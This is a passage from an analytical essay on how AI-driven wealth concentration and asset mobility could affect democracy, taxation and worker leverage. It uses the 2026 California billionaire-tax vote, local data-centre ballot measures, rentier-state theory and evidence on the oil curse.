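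The remaining explanation is that the rich capture the democratic process, for example by lobbying or threatening to invest less. In the United States, legislators' votes follow the opinions of their richer constituents more closely than those of poorer ones. But Scheve and Stasavage warn against treating low taxes as proof of capture, since countries have often ended up with similar policies even when they gave the rich very different opportunities for influence.

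### What AI could do to the distribution of wealth

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel make the most discussed forecast of extreme inequality from AI. They think Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he claimed that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. More tools are of little use without more workers to use them, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. But if robots and AI can do all the work, they argue, more capital would be useful even without more workers. This correction would then stop, and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital.

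A country's income would become at least as unequal as its wealth. Trammell and Patel give the US Gini coefficient as 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. In the two-group model, an increase from 0.42 to 0.75 would raise the majority's preferred tax rate from about 47% to about 83%. The rich would lose 78% of their income under majority rule, up from 40%.

Even this probably understates the change, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing. An old house in Kansas City gains little from automation. Shares in companies should gain much more, but 42% of Americans owned no publicly traded shares in 2022, and Trammell and Patel estimate that the Gini coefficient for these shares is well over 0.9. With full automation, Trammell and Patel expect a Gini coefficient for income of perhaps 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned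 the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Figures for AI shares alone are scarce, but ownership of private AI companies is probably even more concentrated. The share of American corporate capital in private firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025, and ordinary savers can rarely invest in them. Anthropic's stock market offering will let the public invest, but the gains so far will have gone to founders, staff and earlier investors. At the top of the offering's price range, Amazon's and Alphabet's stakes in Anthropic would together be worth about $400 billion. Anyone whose pension fund holds Amazon or Alphabet shares owns a small part of this, but only the 58% who own shares can benefit in this way.

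The forecast depends on full automation. Trammell and Patel accept that if some important work still needs people, AI could increase labour's share of income, because that work would become the scarce input. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht criticises their essay for conflating several questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. He separates their claim that labour's share will fall to zero from their claim that only a global, progressive tax on capital could then contain inequality. The distinction is useful because, as long as workers are needed, a tax on capital can fall partly on them if it reduces investment and so lowers wages.

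The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that property law would survive unchanged in a world where AI did everything. Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* reports that he also expects people to find new kinds of valuable work, as they did when farming stopped employing most of them. His point about property is stronger, because a share certificate is worth something only while courts and police enforce it, and an elite that owned nearly everything would still need them to do so.

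Acemoglu expects less from AI than Trammell and Patel do, but he worries about its effect on democracy. In *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he says there is little evidence of wide adoption outside coding and that employment in customer service has barely changed. In his new book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, he describes shared prosperity as the main promise that held liberal democracies together. He does not think liberal democracy could continue if more than half of the population became jobless and felt dispensable.

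Earlier in the year Acemoglu warned that if the United States goes on "destroying jobs [and] creating more inequality", its democracy will not survive. He told Angelo (2026), in *The Nobel laureate who cowrote ‘Why Nations Fail’ warns U.S. democracy won’t survive*, that wealth taxes may be necessary but are not enough, because workers of all skills need to take part in growth. The policy analyst Adam Thierer replied in the same article that new technology is how societies get better jobs. Acemoglu's position goes beyond his model with Robinson, in which the poor care only about income and a large enough transfer would satisfy them.

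### What each outcome would mean for public control

If AI raises wages and its gains spread widely, Boix's theory predicts that the rich will tolerate majority rule because it would take little from them. Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts the same tolerance but also little demand for new forms of control. People who are doing well may be content to leave decisions about AI to the companies.

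The theories differ most on the effect of a moderate rise in inequality. In Boix's account, it makes the rich more hostile to public control from the start. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, it may make public control more likely, because the public has a reason to organise and the owners still lose less by conceding than by fighting.

If Trammell and Patel are right, both theories predict fierce resistance, and Rau and Stokes's results suggest that existing democracies would be at greater risk. France before 1914 shows that a majority can also keep the vote for decades and leave the largest fortunes alone. Trammell and Patel think redistribution would be politically easier in a democracy once income no longer rewarded hard work. They see a greater obstacle in owners' ability to build their next factory or data centre in another country, since they would then not need to fight the majority.

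## Which AI assets can leave, and how that limits taxation and regulation

Owners who dislike a tax can fight the voters who chose it, or they can leave and take the taxable asset with them. In *A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government* (1985), Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued that the power to leave helped create early European parliaments. Kings needed money for wars, but trade goods, unlike land, could be hidden or moved. A king who wanted to tax trade therefore had to bargain with merchants and give them some influence over policy, and owners gained more influence the more easily they could escape a tax.

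Boix expects owners who can leave to resist democracy less, because a majority cannot tax them heavily. But that limit also means the majority gains less when it wins.

### The ceiling on a tax

Suppose an owner earns 10 at home before tax and could keep 7 elsewhere after moving costs and taxes. A home tax of 30% would also leave the owner with 7, so at any higher rate the owner does better by leaving. An owner who could keep 9 elsewhere would leave at any rate above 10%.

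The table adds this ceiling to the two-group model, with the rich as 10% of the population and receiving 60% of income.

| What an owner could earn elsewhere, for each 10 at home | Tax the majority sets | Poor person's income | Rich person's income | Loss to the rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner cannot leave | 56% | 0.60 | 3.07 | 49% |
| 7 | 30% | 0.57 | 4.46 | 26% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.50 | 5.50 | 8% |

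If ruling by force would cost the rich 40% of their income, they would use force when they cannot leave and accept democracy in the other two cases. A tax ceiling of 30% costs the poor little, because in this model the highest rates mostly waste income. With a ceiling of 10%, the poor lose about two-thirds of what they would have gained from the vote. An elite may therefore tolerate elections because voters can't take much from it.

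With a ceiling of 10%, each poor person also has less than the 0.56 they would get from a revolt that destroyed half of the economy. But owners who can escape a tax can often escape a revolution too, which leaves less for the rebels to seize.

John Freeman and Dennis Quinn tested part of this argument in *The Economic Origins of Democracy Reconsidered* (2012), using data on countries since the Second World War. In dictatorships open to international finance, rich families can spread their wealth across many countries. Freeman and Quinn expected these families to lose less from democracy at home and to be worse at organising against it. They found that financially closed dictatorships were most likely to democratise when inequality was moderate, as Acemoglu and Robinson predict, while in financially open ones the chance rose with inequality.

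This supports the mobility argument. It may also help explain why Houle found no overall effect of inequality on transitions, since both patterns could be hidden in a study that mixes open and closed dictatorships. But governments choose whether to open their financial systems, and those that do may differ in other ways that favour democracy.

### When a government answers a threat to leave

A threat to leave works only on a government that wants the owner to stay. William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder set out when such a threat works in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (2017), which turns the economist Albert Hirschman's terms into a game-theoretic model.

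A government takes something worth 1 from a citizen, for example through a tax. The citizen can leave and get *E*, accept the loss and get 0, or complain, which lowers the citizen's payoff by *c*. If the citizen complains, the government can give back what it took or ignore the complaint. If it ignores the complaint, the citizen can still leave or stay. The government gets *L* if the citizen stays.

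A citizen whose complaint has failed will leave only if *E* is above 0. If the government expects the citizen to stay, it keeps what it took and ignores the complaint. If it expects the citizen to leave, it gives way only if the *L* it would lose is greater than the 1 it took. So complaining works only for someone who can credibly leave and on whom the government depends. Even then, the citizen will complain only if the result, 1 − *c*, is better than leaving at once.

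In this model, if a company never campaigns against a tax, it is hard to tell whether the company has no power over the government or so much that the government never proposed the tax.

### Before and after the money is spent

An owner that could easily go elsewhere can lose that option once it invests. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described this as an "obsolescing bargain" between multinational companies and the countries that host them. A mining company that has not yet chosen a site can get low taxes by making governments compete. Once it has dug the mine, it cannot move it, and the government can demand better terms. Investors expect this, so they ask for contracts that bind the government or choose projects that pay back quickly.

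Data centres closely follow the first half of Vernon's pattern. Applied Digital, a data-centre developer, first considered Fargo, North Dakota, for a large site. Thornton and Ford report in Bloomberg that the company objected to the city's building and franchise fees and moved the project to Harwood, a nearby town of about 800 people. Once a company has built a data centre and connected it to the grid, it can't relocate it in this way.

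The owner of a finished data centre can leave more easily than the owner of a mine, however, because chips age quickly and have to be replaced. A company that a government has treated badly can install its next chips elsewhere. Tenants such as OpenAI and Anthropic can leave even more easily, because they can move their work to another building when a contract ends, while the landlord still owes tax on the old one.

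Training a model takes an enormous amount of immobile equipment, but the finished weights are easy to move. The investment therefore makes the developer more mobile, provided it can find other machines to run the model.

This table lists AI assets from least to most mobile. The order is approximate because no one has measured their mobility on a single scale.

| Asset | Mobility before investment | Mobility after investment | Governments that can reach it |
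|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and grid connections | High, among sites with enough power | Almost none | The town, state and country where they stand |
| Chips | High, within export law | Moderate, because they need another building with power | The host country, and the United States through export controls |
| Staff | Moderate | Moderate, because of families, visas and colleagues | The state and country where they live or work |
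| Founders' residence | High | Moderate while they run the company, high afterwards | Their home state, and for Americans the federal government |
| Intellectual property | High | High on paper, since a company can assign it to a foreign subsidiary | Countries where the company operates or sells |
| Shares | High | Very high | The owner's home, and the country where the company has its legal seat |
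| Model weights | High, wherever compute is available | Highest | Countries that can compel the company, and hardly any once it publishes them |

A town can stop a data centre but can't control the model weights stored there. A state can tax a founder's shares while the founder lives there, but it may lose the right to tax them when the founder moves. In November 2026, American voters decided on measures to stop data centres and measures to tax founders' shares.

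### California's vote on taxing billionaires

Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% on the worldwide wealth of anyone worth at least $1 billion who lived in California on 1 January 2026. It excluded directly owned real estate and most pensions. Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026) estimate in *California Billionaires* that 250 such people held $2.3 trillion in July 2026, equal to about half of the state's annual output. Their wealth grew by 144% between 2023 and 2025, largely because of the AI boom. Most of the revenue would have replaced federal funding cut from health care for people on low incomes.

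Californians rejected the tax by 52.8% to 47.2%. Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* reports that very wealthy opponents gave $378.4 million to the campaign against it, including $102 million from Google co-founder Sergey Brin. The campaign for the tax raised $33.5 million.

In a poll of voters reported by Scripps News, only about half of those with household incomes below $100,000 supported the tax, and nearly 60% of those with higher incomes opposed it. If people voted as the standard tax model assumes, the tax would have won in a landslide, because a few hundred people would have paid it and millions would have benefited.

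Opponents argued throughout the campaign that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income tax. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, made the same argument, as did some of his party's usual allies. In a poll just before the election, 45% of voters preferred to tax billionaires more to fund public services, while 35% thought keeping them in the state should take priority. Yet only 46% supported Proposition 40, and it lost. The threat of exit may have persuaded some people who liked the idea of the tax to oppose the measure, but the poll doesn't separate that reason from distrust of the measure's details.

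The campaign spending suggests that leaving was harder than opponents claimed, since someone who can escape a tax for free has no reason to spend $102 million fighting it. But the opponents' donations totaled about 0.4% of the $100 billion that supporters hoped to raise, so fighting the tax was worth the money even for owners who thought they would probably escape it.

Voters also approved Proposition 42, which bars new state taxes on financial assets and other personal property. Hindustan Times' *California voters pass ban on wealth taxes* reports that the measure led by 2.6 percentage points with about 96% of votes counted when the Associated Press said it would pass. Brin and other billionaires also funded this measure. The state can still impose new taxes on real estate, which owners cannot move elsewhere.

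Opponents of the billionaire tax persuaded voters to pass Proposition 42 and give up the power to impose such a tax for now. Because the measure amends the state constitution, legislators cannot undo it with an ordinary law. Voters can undo it through another initiative, and the union behind the tax has said it may try again in 2028.

### How much wealth had already left

In *The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act*, Jaros and Rauh (2026) estimate that billionaires who publicly moved away before the cutoff reduced the tax base by 28.6%. They count seven people, including Brin, his co-founder Larry Page and the investor Peter Thiel, with about $540 billion between them. They expect the tax to raise about $30 billion. Both economists work at the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford University.

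Departures explain less than half of the gap between that figure and the supporters' $100 billion. According to California Political Review's *Billionaire tax could cost California $39 billion, Stanford economists say* (2026), removing the seven movers lowers the estimate to about $72 billion. Most of the remaining reduction comes from assuming that legal challenges would cost the state about half of what was left.

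Gabriel Zucman, an economist who helped shape the proposal, replied that some of the seven had probably not legally left. International Business Times UK's *California Voters Reject Prop 40 Billionaire Tax After Seven Moguls Fled* reports his view that Brin likely remained a resident for tax purposes because of his continuing ties to California. Fox Business' *Google co-founder rips California billionaire tax* describes Brin as living on the Nevada side of Lake Tahoe and spending every other week at Google's California headquarters. The state's residency rules are strict, and the final text of the measure appeared only about a month before the cutoff.

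Boll and his co-authors therefore expected the tax to raise about $104 billion, and still $89 billion if Page, Thiel and two others had successfully left. Page accounts for most of the difference. California's four richest residents held 41% of the state's billionaire wealth, so the revenue depended heavily on where a handful of people lived and worked in December 2025.

The economists also disagree about how long the losses would last. Jaros and Rauh estimate that departures would cost California so much income tax that the state would end up $38.9 billion worse off in present value. That result assumes the losses are permanent. At a discount rate of 1.5%, a permanent loss of $1 billion a year is worth about $67 billion today ($1 billion / 0.015), while the same loss over five years is worth less than $5 billion. Boll and colleagues object that it makes no sense to assume that a one-time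 tax would cause permanent departures, because if California imposed no further wealth tax, some people would return and new fortunes would replace others that had left.

Boll and his co-authors also think the departing billionaires pay much less income tax than the Stanford economists assume. California taxes gains only when owners sell, and the richest rarely sell. The four richest residents together paid about $0.27 billion a year from 2019 to 2025, or 0.07% of their company wealth. Boll and his co-authors estimate that the state would lose $0.51 billion a year in their scenario with the most departures. Even if permanent, that loss would have a present value of about $34 billion at the same discount rate, well below the $89 billion the tax would raise. The amount of income tax at stake therefore matters as much as how long people stay away.

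An earlier summary of the Stanford work, *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, makes a good case that California could not credibly promise to tax wealth only once. The measure would have permanently removed a cap on taxes on such wealth, and voters had already extended a "temporary" income tax increase from 2012. This is the commitment problem in reverse, since billionaires did not believe the majority's promise to stop taxing their wealth. Proposition 42 gives them some of the assurance they lacked, though a later majority can withdraw it.

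### Do rich people move?

Evidence from other taxes suggests that most rich people stay, but the very richest are more mobile. Cristobal Young, Charles Varner, Ithai Lurie and Richard Prisinzano examined American tax records from 1999 to 2011 in *Millionaire Migration and Taxation of the Elite* (2016). About 2.4% of households earning at least $1 million a year moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9% of the whole population. People with such incomes often own a local business, have a working spouse or depend on local contacts.

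California's experience after 2012 supports this. Rauh and Shyu (2019), in *Behavioral Responses to State Income Taxation of High Earners*, studied an increase of up to 3 percentage points in the state's top income tax rates. In the following year, an extra 0.8% of the residential tax base in the top bracket left the state. Within two years, changes in behaviour had eliminated 60.9% of the expected extra revenue, but departures accounted for only 9.5% of that loss. Most of it came from people who stayed and reported less taxable income. Legislators who consider only departures may therefore underestimate how much revenue they will lose.

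Billionaires respond more to taxes. A study by Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson, cited by Boll et al., found that state taxes on inheritances reduce by 35% the number of Forbes 400 billionaires who die in a state. These taxes average about 8.25% for billionaires, who have decades of warning. If the effect is proportional to the tax rate, a 5% wealth tax announced well in advance would drive away about 21% of the tax base.

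In Spain and Switzerland, where regions set their own wealth taxes, researchers estimate that each additional percentage point of annual tax drives away roughly 10% of the taxable wealth. Revenue is highest at a rate of 1/*e*, where *e* is this sensitivity, or 10% a year. At this sensitivity, a 1% annual tax in California would collect 88% of what it would if nobody moved, after subtracting lost income tax. An annual tax also shrinks the fortunes it taxes, and Boll et al. find that accounting for this lowers the revenue-maximizing rate to 3.8%.

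These calculations suggest that mobility still leaves room for fairly high taxes on the rich as a group. They are less reliable for AI fortunes. The Spanish and Swiss studies cover many thousands of millionaires, whose decisions average out, whereas one move by Larry Page changes California's revenue by billions.

Founders who still run their companies have reasons to stay. Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's board that he was considering leaving California because of the billionaire tax. The Straits Times' *Meta offers Zuckerberg new shares to keep him in California* reports that a board committee considered his presence at headquarters "critically important", especially for the company's AI work. Meta agreed to issue him non-voting shares that he could sell to pay the tax, and he promised to live for eight years wherever Meta has its headquarters. KSL's *Zuckerberg makes deal with Meta to help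 him pay billionaire tax* reports that the promise has an exception for "material unforeseen circumstances". Clark, Golder and Golder's game would predict such a concession, since he could credibly leave and Meta depended on him.

The agreement also protected Zuckerberg's control. He had warned that the tax might force him to sell voting shares and leave him with less than 53% of the votes. The new shares let him pay a bill of more than $11 billion without selling his voting shares. A wealth tax can therefore take a large sum from a founder without weakening his control, if the company helps.

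AI companies themselves showed little sign of leaving. Start-ups based in California received 81.6% of American start-up investment in the first half of 2026, up from an average of 47.7% between 2006 and 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI account for much of the increase, so the figure is weak evidence about smaller firms. But the companies whose founders would have owed the most under California's proposed tax kept raising money there.

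### Forty-one votes on data centres

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. The National Law Review reports that they favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. Many measures apply only to projects above a certain size, often 25 megawatts of electrical demand, so they apply to the largest AI sites but not to ordinary data centres. Others require residents' approval for major projects, restrict building on farmland or pause new permits for a period such as 180 days.

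Other sources give different totals, because states keep no common list of such measures and analysts differ on which ones to count. Thornton and Ford cite a consulting firm's count of at least 45, which they describe as largely municipal. Mother Jones gives "nearly 40". Some measures are hard to classify, such as the one in Harwood, which covered industrial development in general. Still, all three sources report that restrictions won almost everywhere.

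Harwood was the exception. Applied Digital began building its data centre there less than a month after residents learned of the project in September 2025. Opponents needed 40 signatures for a ballot measure and collected 91 in three days. But the mayor and the local chamber of commerce campaigned against the measure, and about three-quarters of voters rejected it.

According to Vernon's theory, Harwood should have been in a strong position because Applied Digital had already begun to build. But a councilman warned that the company might respond by asking to de-annex its land, which would remove the site and its tax revenue from the town. A small town therefore cannot assume that a facility will stay in its jurisdiction just because the building is hard to move.

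State law further weakens the towns' position because it often protects approved projects from rules adopted later. Local limits therefore apply mainly to data centres that companies have not started, when they can most easily go elsewhere. Once a company has built a data centre, it cannot easily move, but the law often prevents the town from using that advantage.

### Why the results differed

The two sets of votes are consistent with the idea that voters can control only assets that cannot leave, but they differ in too many other ways to prove it.

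California's vote was statewide, while the local measures were mostly in towns whose residents might live beside the site. A resident can picture a data centre's noise and its effect on the electricity bill more easily than a wealth tax's effect on a state budget. California's Democrats were also divided, as were the rich. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, supported the tax even though it would have cost him about $10 billion, based on CBS News's estimate of his wealth.

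The effect of spending is harder to assess. Opponents of the billionaire tax outspent its supporters by about 11 to 1. Mother Jones repeats a claim that companies and their allies outspent local groups by about 100 to 1 in the data-centre campaigns and still lost. If this is right, money alone cannot explain the California result. But the figure comes from Data Center Resistance, a group that campaigned for the limits, and if the local groups spent very little, even 100 times as much may not be a large sum.

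The mobility theory also helps explain the data-centre votes. Most of the projects had not yet been built, so developers could take them elsewhere as easily as a billionaire could move to Nevada. The threat to leave failed because many voters wanted the projects to go elsewhere. In the terms of Clark, Golder and Golder's game, *L* was low, and a community that doesn't value a company's presence has no reason to make concessions to keep it. In Harwood and in California, leaders whom voters might trust warned them that they would lose tax revenue they needed, and both proposals failed. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that dependence on revenue matters at least as much as whether the asset can move.

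Local victories may also do little to limit AI companies as a whole. A developer that faces a 25-megawatt cap in one town can build in the next, as Applied Digital did when it left Fargo for Harwood. The same lawyers' review reports early signs that data centres with approval and power are becoming more valuable, because new limits protect them from competition and let their owners charge higher rents. The voters may therefore have made existing owners of compute richer. If limits spread widely enough to slow construction everywhere, companies would have less compute overall, but those with approved sites would hold a larger share of it.

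### Closing off the exits

A larger jurisdiction leaves an owner fewer places to go. Oregon has paused certain permits for new and expanded data centres across the state. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, wants an immediate moratorium there until the state has written more thorough rules. A developer can avoid a town's cap by building a few miles away, but to avoid a moratorium in Texas it would have to find land, power and workers in another state. Other states may welcome the project, so even Texas could lose investment to them.

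Taxing at the national level makes the biggest difference for personal wealth, because far fewer people would leave to avoid the tax. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and those who renounce citizenship can owe income tax on all their unrealised gains, currently at a rate of 23.8%. For most AI founders, that would cost far more than California's 5%. Newsom opposed Proposition 40 but supports a national minimum tax on people worth more than $100 million. A national tax would need a majority in Congress, though, because a state's voters cannot put it on the ballot themselves.

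Governments can also base taxes and rules on where a company's customers are, since a company cannot take its customers with it when it moves. California already does this with its corporate tax. A company that makes 20% of its American sales in California pays the state's tax on 20% of its American profits, wherever its owner lives. Regulators can likewise set conditions for any AI service sold to their residents, and a company would still have to meet them if it moved its headquarters or copied its weights to another country.

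The company can still refuse to serve the place. This is a serious threat to a small country that depends on a foreign AI service, because the company would lose little by leaving. A company that left a market as large as the United States or the European Union would give up a large share of the revenue that pays for the next generation of chips. An AI company that left the United States would still need American-designed chips, and American export law applies to those chips even abroad.

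## When owners and governments need fewer workers and taxpayers

People who cannot stop a company from leaving still have some power over it while it needs their work. Workers can refuse to work and taxpayers can refuse to pay, and refusing has more effect when nobody else can supply what they withhold. Carvalho fears that elites will stop sharing once machines can do everything, but the power of workers and taxpayers can shrink long before then.

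### What a strike costs the owners

Suppose a company produces goods worth 100 a day and pays its workers half the value of what they produce. Workers who produce 60 of that 100 go on strike. The company loses 60 a day in output but saves 30 in wages, so the strike costs its owners 30 a day. The strikers want a binding say over which jobs the company automates, and granting this would cost the owners 300 in total. After ten days, the strike has cost the owners as much as agreeing would have.

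The table shows what happens as machines take over more of the production.

| Daily output that stops | Wages saved per day | Owners' loss per day | Days until the loss reaches 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 30 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 60 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 300 |

Many families could survive ten days without pay, but very few could survive 300.

A strike for higher pay keeps more of its force when workers produce less. A 10% raise for workers who produce 60 would cost the owners 3 a day, a tenth of what they lose each day of the strike. For workers who produce 2, the raise would cost 0.1 a day, also a tenth of the daily loss. A small remaining workforce might therefore still win good wages for itself, but it would have little power to win anything for the wider public.

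The figures in the table apply only if the rest of the company keeps running during a strike. If the workers who produce 2 also control the power supply, their strike stops everything and costs the owners 99 a day, so the loss reaches 300 in just over three days. A few data centre technicians could therefore have more leverage than thousands of office workers.

AI can also weaken a strike by workers the company still employs. If software could cover two-thirds of the missing work in the first row, output would fall by only 20 while the company saved 30 in wages. The owners would gain 10 from the strike, before the cost of the software. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect unions to lose leverage because employers will have AI as an alternative to union members.

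### Governments that live on taxes

Governments also depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly's argument that states became more inclusive because they relied on citizens for labour, taxes and military service. They add that a state cannot collect taxes by force alone, since it needs most people to pay voluntarily.

A rentier state is funded mainly by income from a resource, usually oil, and so depends little on taxing its people. If taxpayers withhold a tenth of what they owe, a government that gets 90% of its revenue from them loses 9% of its budget and may have to negotiate, while one that gets 25% from them loses 2.5% and can probably wait.

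According to rentier-state theory, oil money helps autocrats in two ways. It lets them keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say in government, and it funds the police and patronage, meaning jobs and favours for supporters. The effect of low taxes is more doubtful, because people who pay no tax may still want control of the oil money. In the revolt model, a ruler with a large oil income also has more for rebels to seize.

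### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this theory to AI. They argue that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits, or can threaten their hold on power. A state builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. Technology companies offer high salaries and free meals because their engineers could go to a competitor. If AI does the work more cheaply, and a few companies and states control it, their money will come from AI and they will have less reason to invest in people.

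Drago and Laine use teachers as an example. Parents may always prefer a human teacher, but a government that no longer needs educated workers would have no financial reason to fund schools, and parents without wages could not pay the teacher themselves.

They expect the curse to be stronger than the oil curse. An oil state still needs people in its ministries and police force, whereas AI could take over much of that work. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do. And a state that taxed AI to support its people might fall behind others that spent the money on more AI.

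The argument holds only if AI replaces nearly all labour, a few people or organisations keep control of it, and leaders value people mainly for their money or the threat they pose. The last condition is the least convincing for democracies. Retired people produce little, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care because retired people vote and most younger people expect to grow old. Drago and Laine do count votes among people's sources of power, so the dispute is over whether votes would still influence leaders once people have lost their economic power.

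Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions change slowly, but they think economic incentives outweigh them in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who found that nearly all farming societies became hierarchical and that industry later favored freer ones. That is good evidence that technology shapes politics over centuries, but it is little help in judging whether a democracy could resist those incentives for the next thirty years.

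### Gradual disempowerment

Drago and Laine worry mainly about elites who stop caring for everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think elites could lose control too, without anyone intending it.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to function, which limits how badly they can treat them. Human police officers, for example, may refuse an order. The researchers think we underestimate this dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

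Competition then pushes companies to replace people, because a company that insists on human managers loses business to one that lets AI decide faster. Governments face similar pressure from foreign rivals. Companies that profit from automation can also use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further automation easier. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to propose, write and interpret laws. In the worst case, people would be unable to get even food and shelter.

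This argument also requires AI to become a better substitute for people in most roles, but its most doubtful assumption is that people will fail to resist in time. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out organised opposition and the conflict it would cause. Fear of AI could also set off a political crisis before AI has replaced many people, just as bank customers who fear a collapse can cause one by withdrawing their money.

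The November votes against data centres are a small example of such opposition. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that resisting in one area is not enough while pressure from the others keeps building. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but he does not show that the opposition would win. It would have a better chance early on, when a ten-day strike can still achieve what might later take 300 days.

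### What oil did to democracy

The comparison with oil can be tested, although researchers have disagreed about the results. Ross's research review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. It also linked petroleum to some kinds of corruption and, under certain conditions, to violent conflict.

But oil countries may differ from others in ways that would have made them autocratic anyway. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 onward. It found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they grew more reliant on natural resources. Of the 53 resource-reliant countries it examined, only eight fitted the pattern of a resource curse.

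*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that Haber and Menaldo were right about the period before the 1970s but wrong about the years since about 1980. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person before 1918, and foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. One study the paper cites estimates that nationalisation raised governments' share of the profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

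Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries democratized at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500 of oil per person. Oil producers did become slightly more democratic, so comparing them only with their own past hides how far they fell behind the rest of the world.

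This reply is convincing about the timing, though Andersen and Ross acknowledge they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause. Their main estimates of the effect are also modest. An increase in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. They think these figures are too low because their model treats democracies and autocracies alike.

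The causation can also run the other way. *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a summary from New York University's Development Research Institute, describes Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte's argument that conflict and poor institutions make countries dependent on resources. If people are afraid to build factories, oil may be all a country has to sell. Andersen and Ross reduce this problem by measuring oil production per person, which doesn't rise just because the rest of the economy is small.

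Oil income alone doesn't determine how a government treats its people. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog found that fear of revolt had pushed most Gulf monarchies, Oman especially, to build welfare states. Omanis got better services but no control of the government.

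Norway had already been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest bureaucracy and working courts, when it discovered oil. It now gets about 30% of state revenue from oil and remains democratic. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, also names Botswana among the countries that have done well. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. Andersen and Ross cite similar research, which found that oil kept autocracies in place but had no average effect on democracies.

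If AI income works like oil income, it will help existing autocrats more than it will endanger established democracies. Countries with weak institutions would need to strengthen them before the money arrives, because a government that no longer needs taxpayers has less reason to accept new limits on its power. Oil began to protect autocrats only after governments took the profits that had gone to foreign companies, so an autocrat who nationalised an AI industry might also become harder to remove.

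However, Norway is a milder test than the scenario Drago and Laine describe. Norwegians kept their jobs and went on paying taxes, and about 70% of state revenue still came from sources other than oil. Every democracy so far has needed most of its people's work.

### Where workers stand in late 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, American workers received 53.0% of nonfarm business output as pay and benefits. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that this was the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Indeed Hiring Lab puts the share in the early 1950s at 65%. In August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the second-quarter share even lower, at 52.9%. The bureau must have revised that figure since, so a change of a tenth of a point means little.

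Much of the decline in labour's share came in the 2000s, long before companies used AI to write code or answer customers. The size of the decline also depends on the measure. Kulveit and colleagues use a measure for the whole economy, which puts labour's share at around 60% for over a century. Neither measure shows how much would stop in a strike, and both include the salaries of executives, who are unlikely to strike.

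The more direct evidence of AI's effect on jobs is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

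The 19% gap comes mainly from reduced hiring and grew from about 15% in July 2025, according to 冷眸 (2026) in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an article on the Chinese website Huxiu. The gap doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs to AI. The article also lists the study's own caveats: the gap shrinks after accounting for education, part of the trend began before generative AI was in wide use, and some national surveys show a smaller gap.

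Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google challenged the explanation, blaming interest rates for the pattern in the first version of the study. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Their result and the study's could both be true, because a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop.

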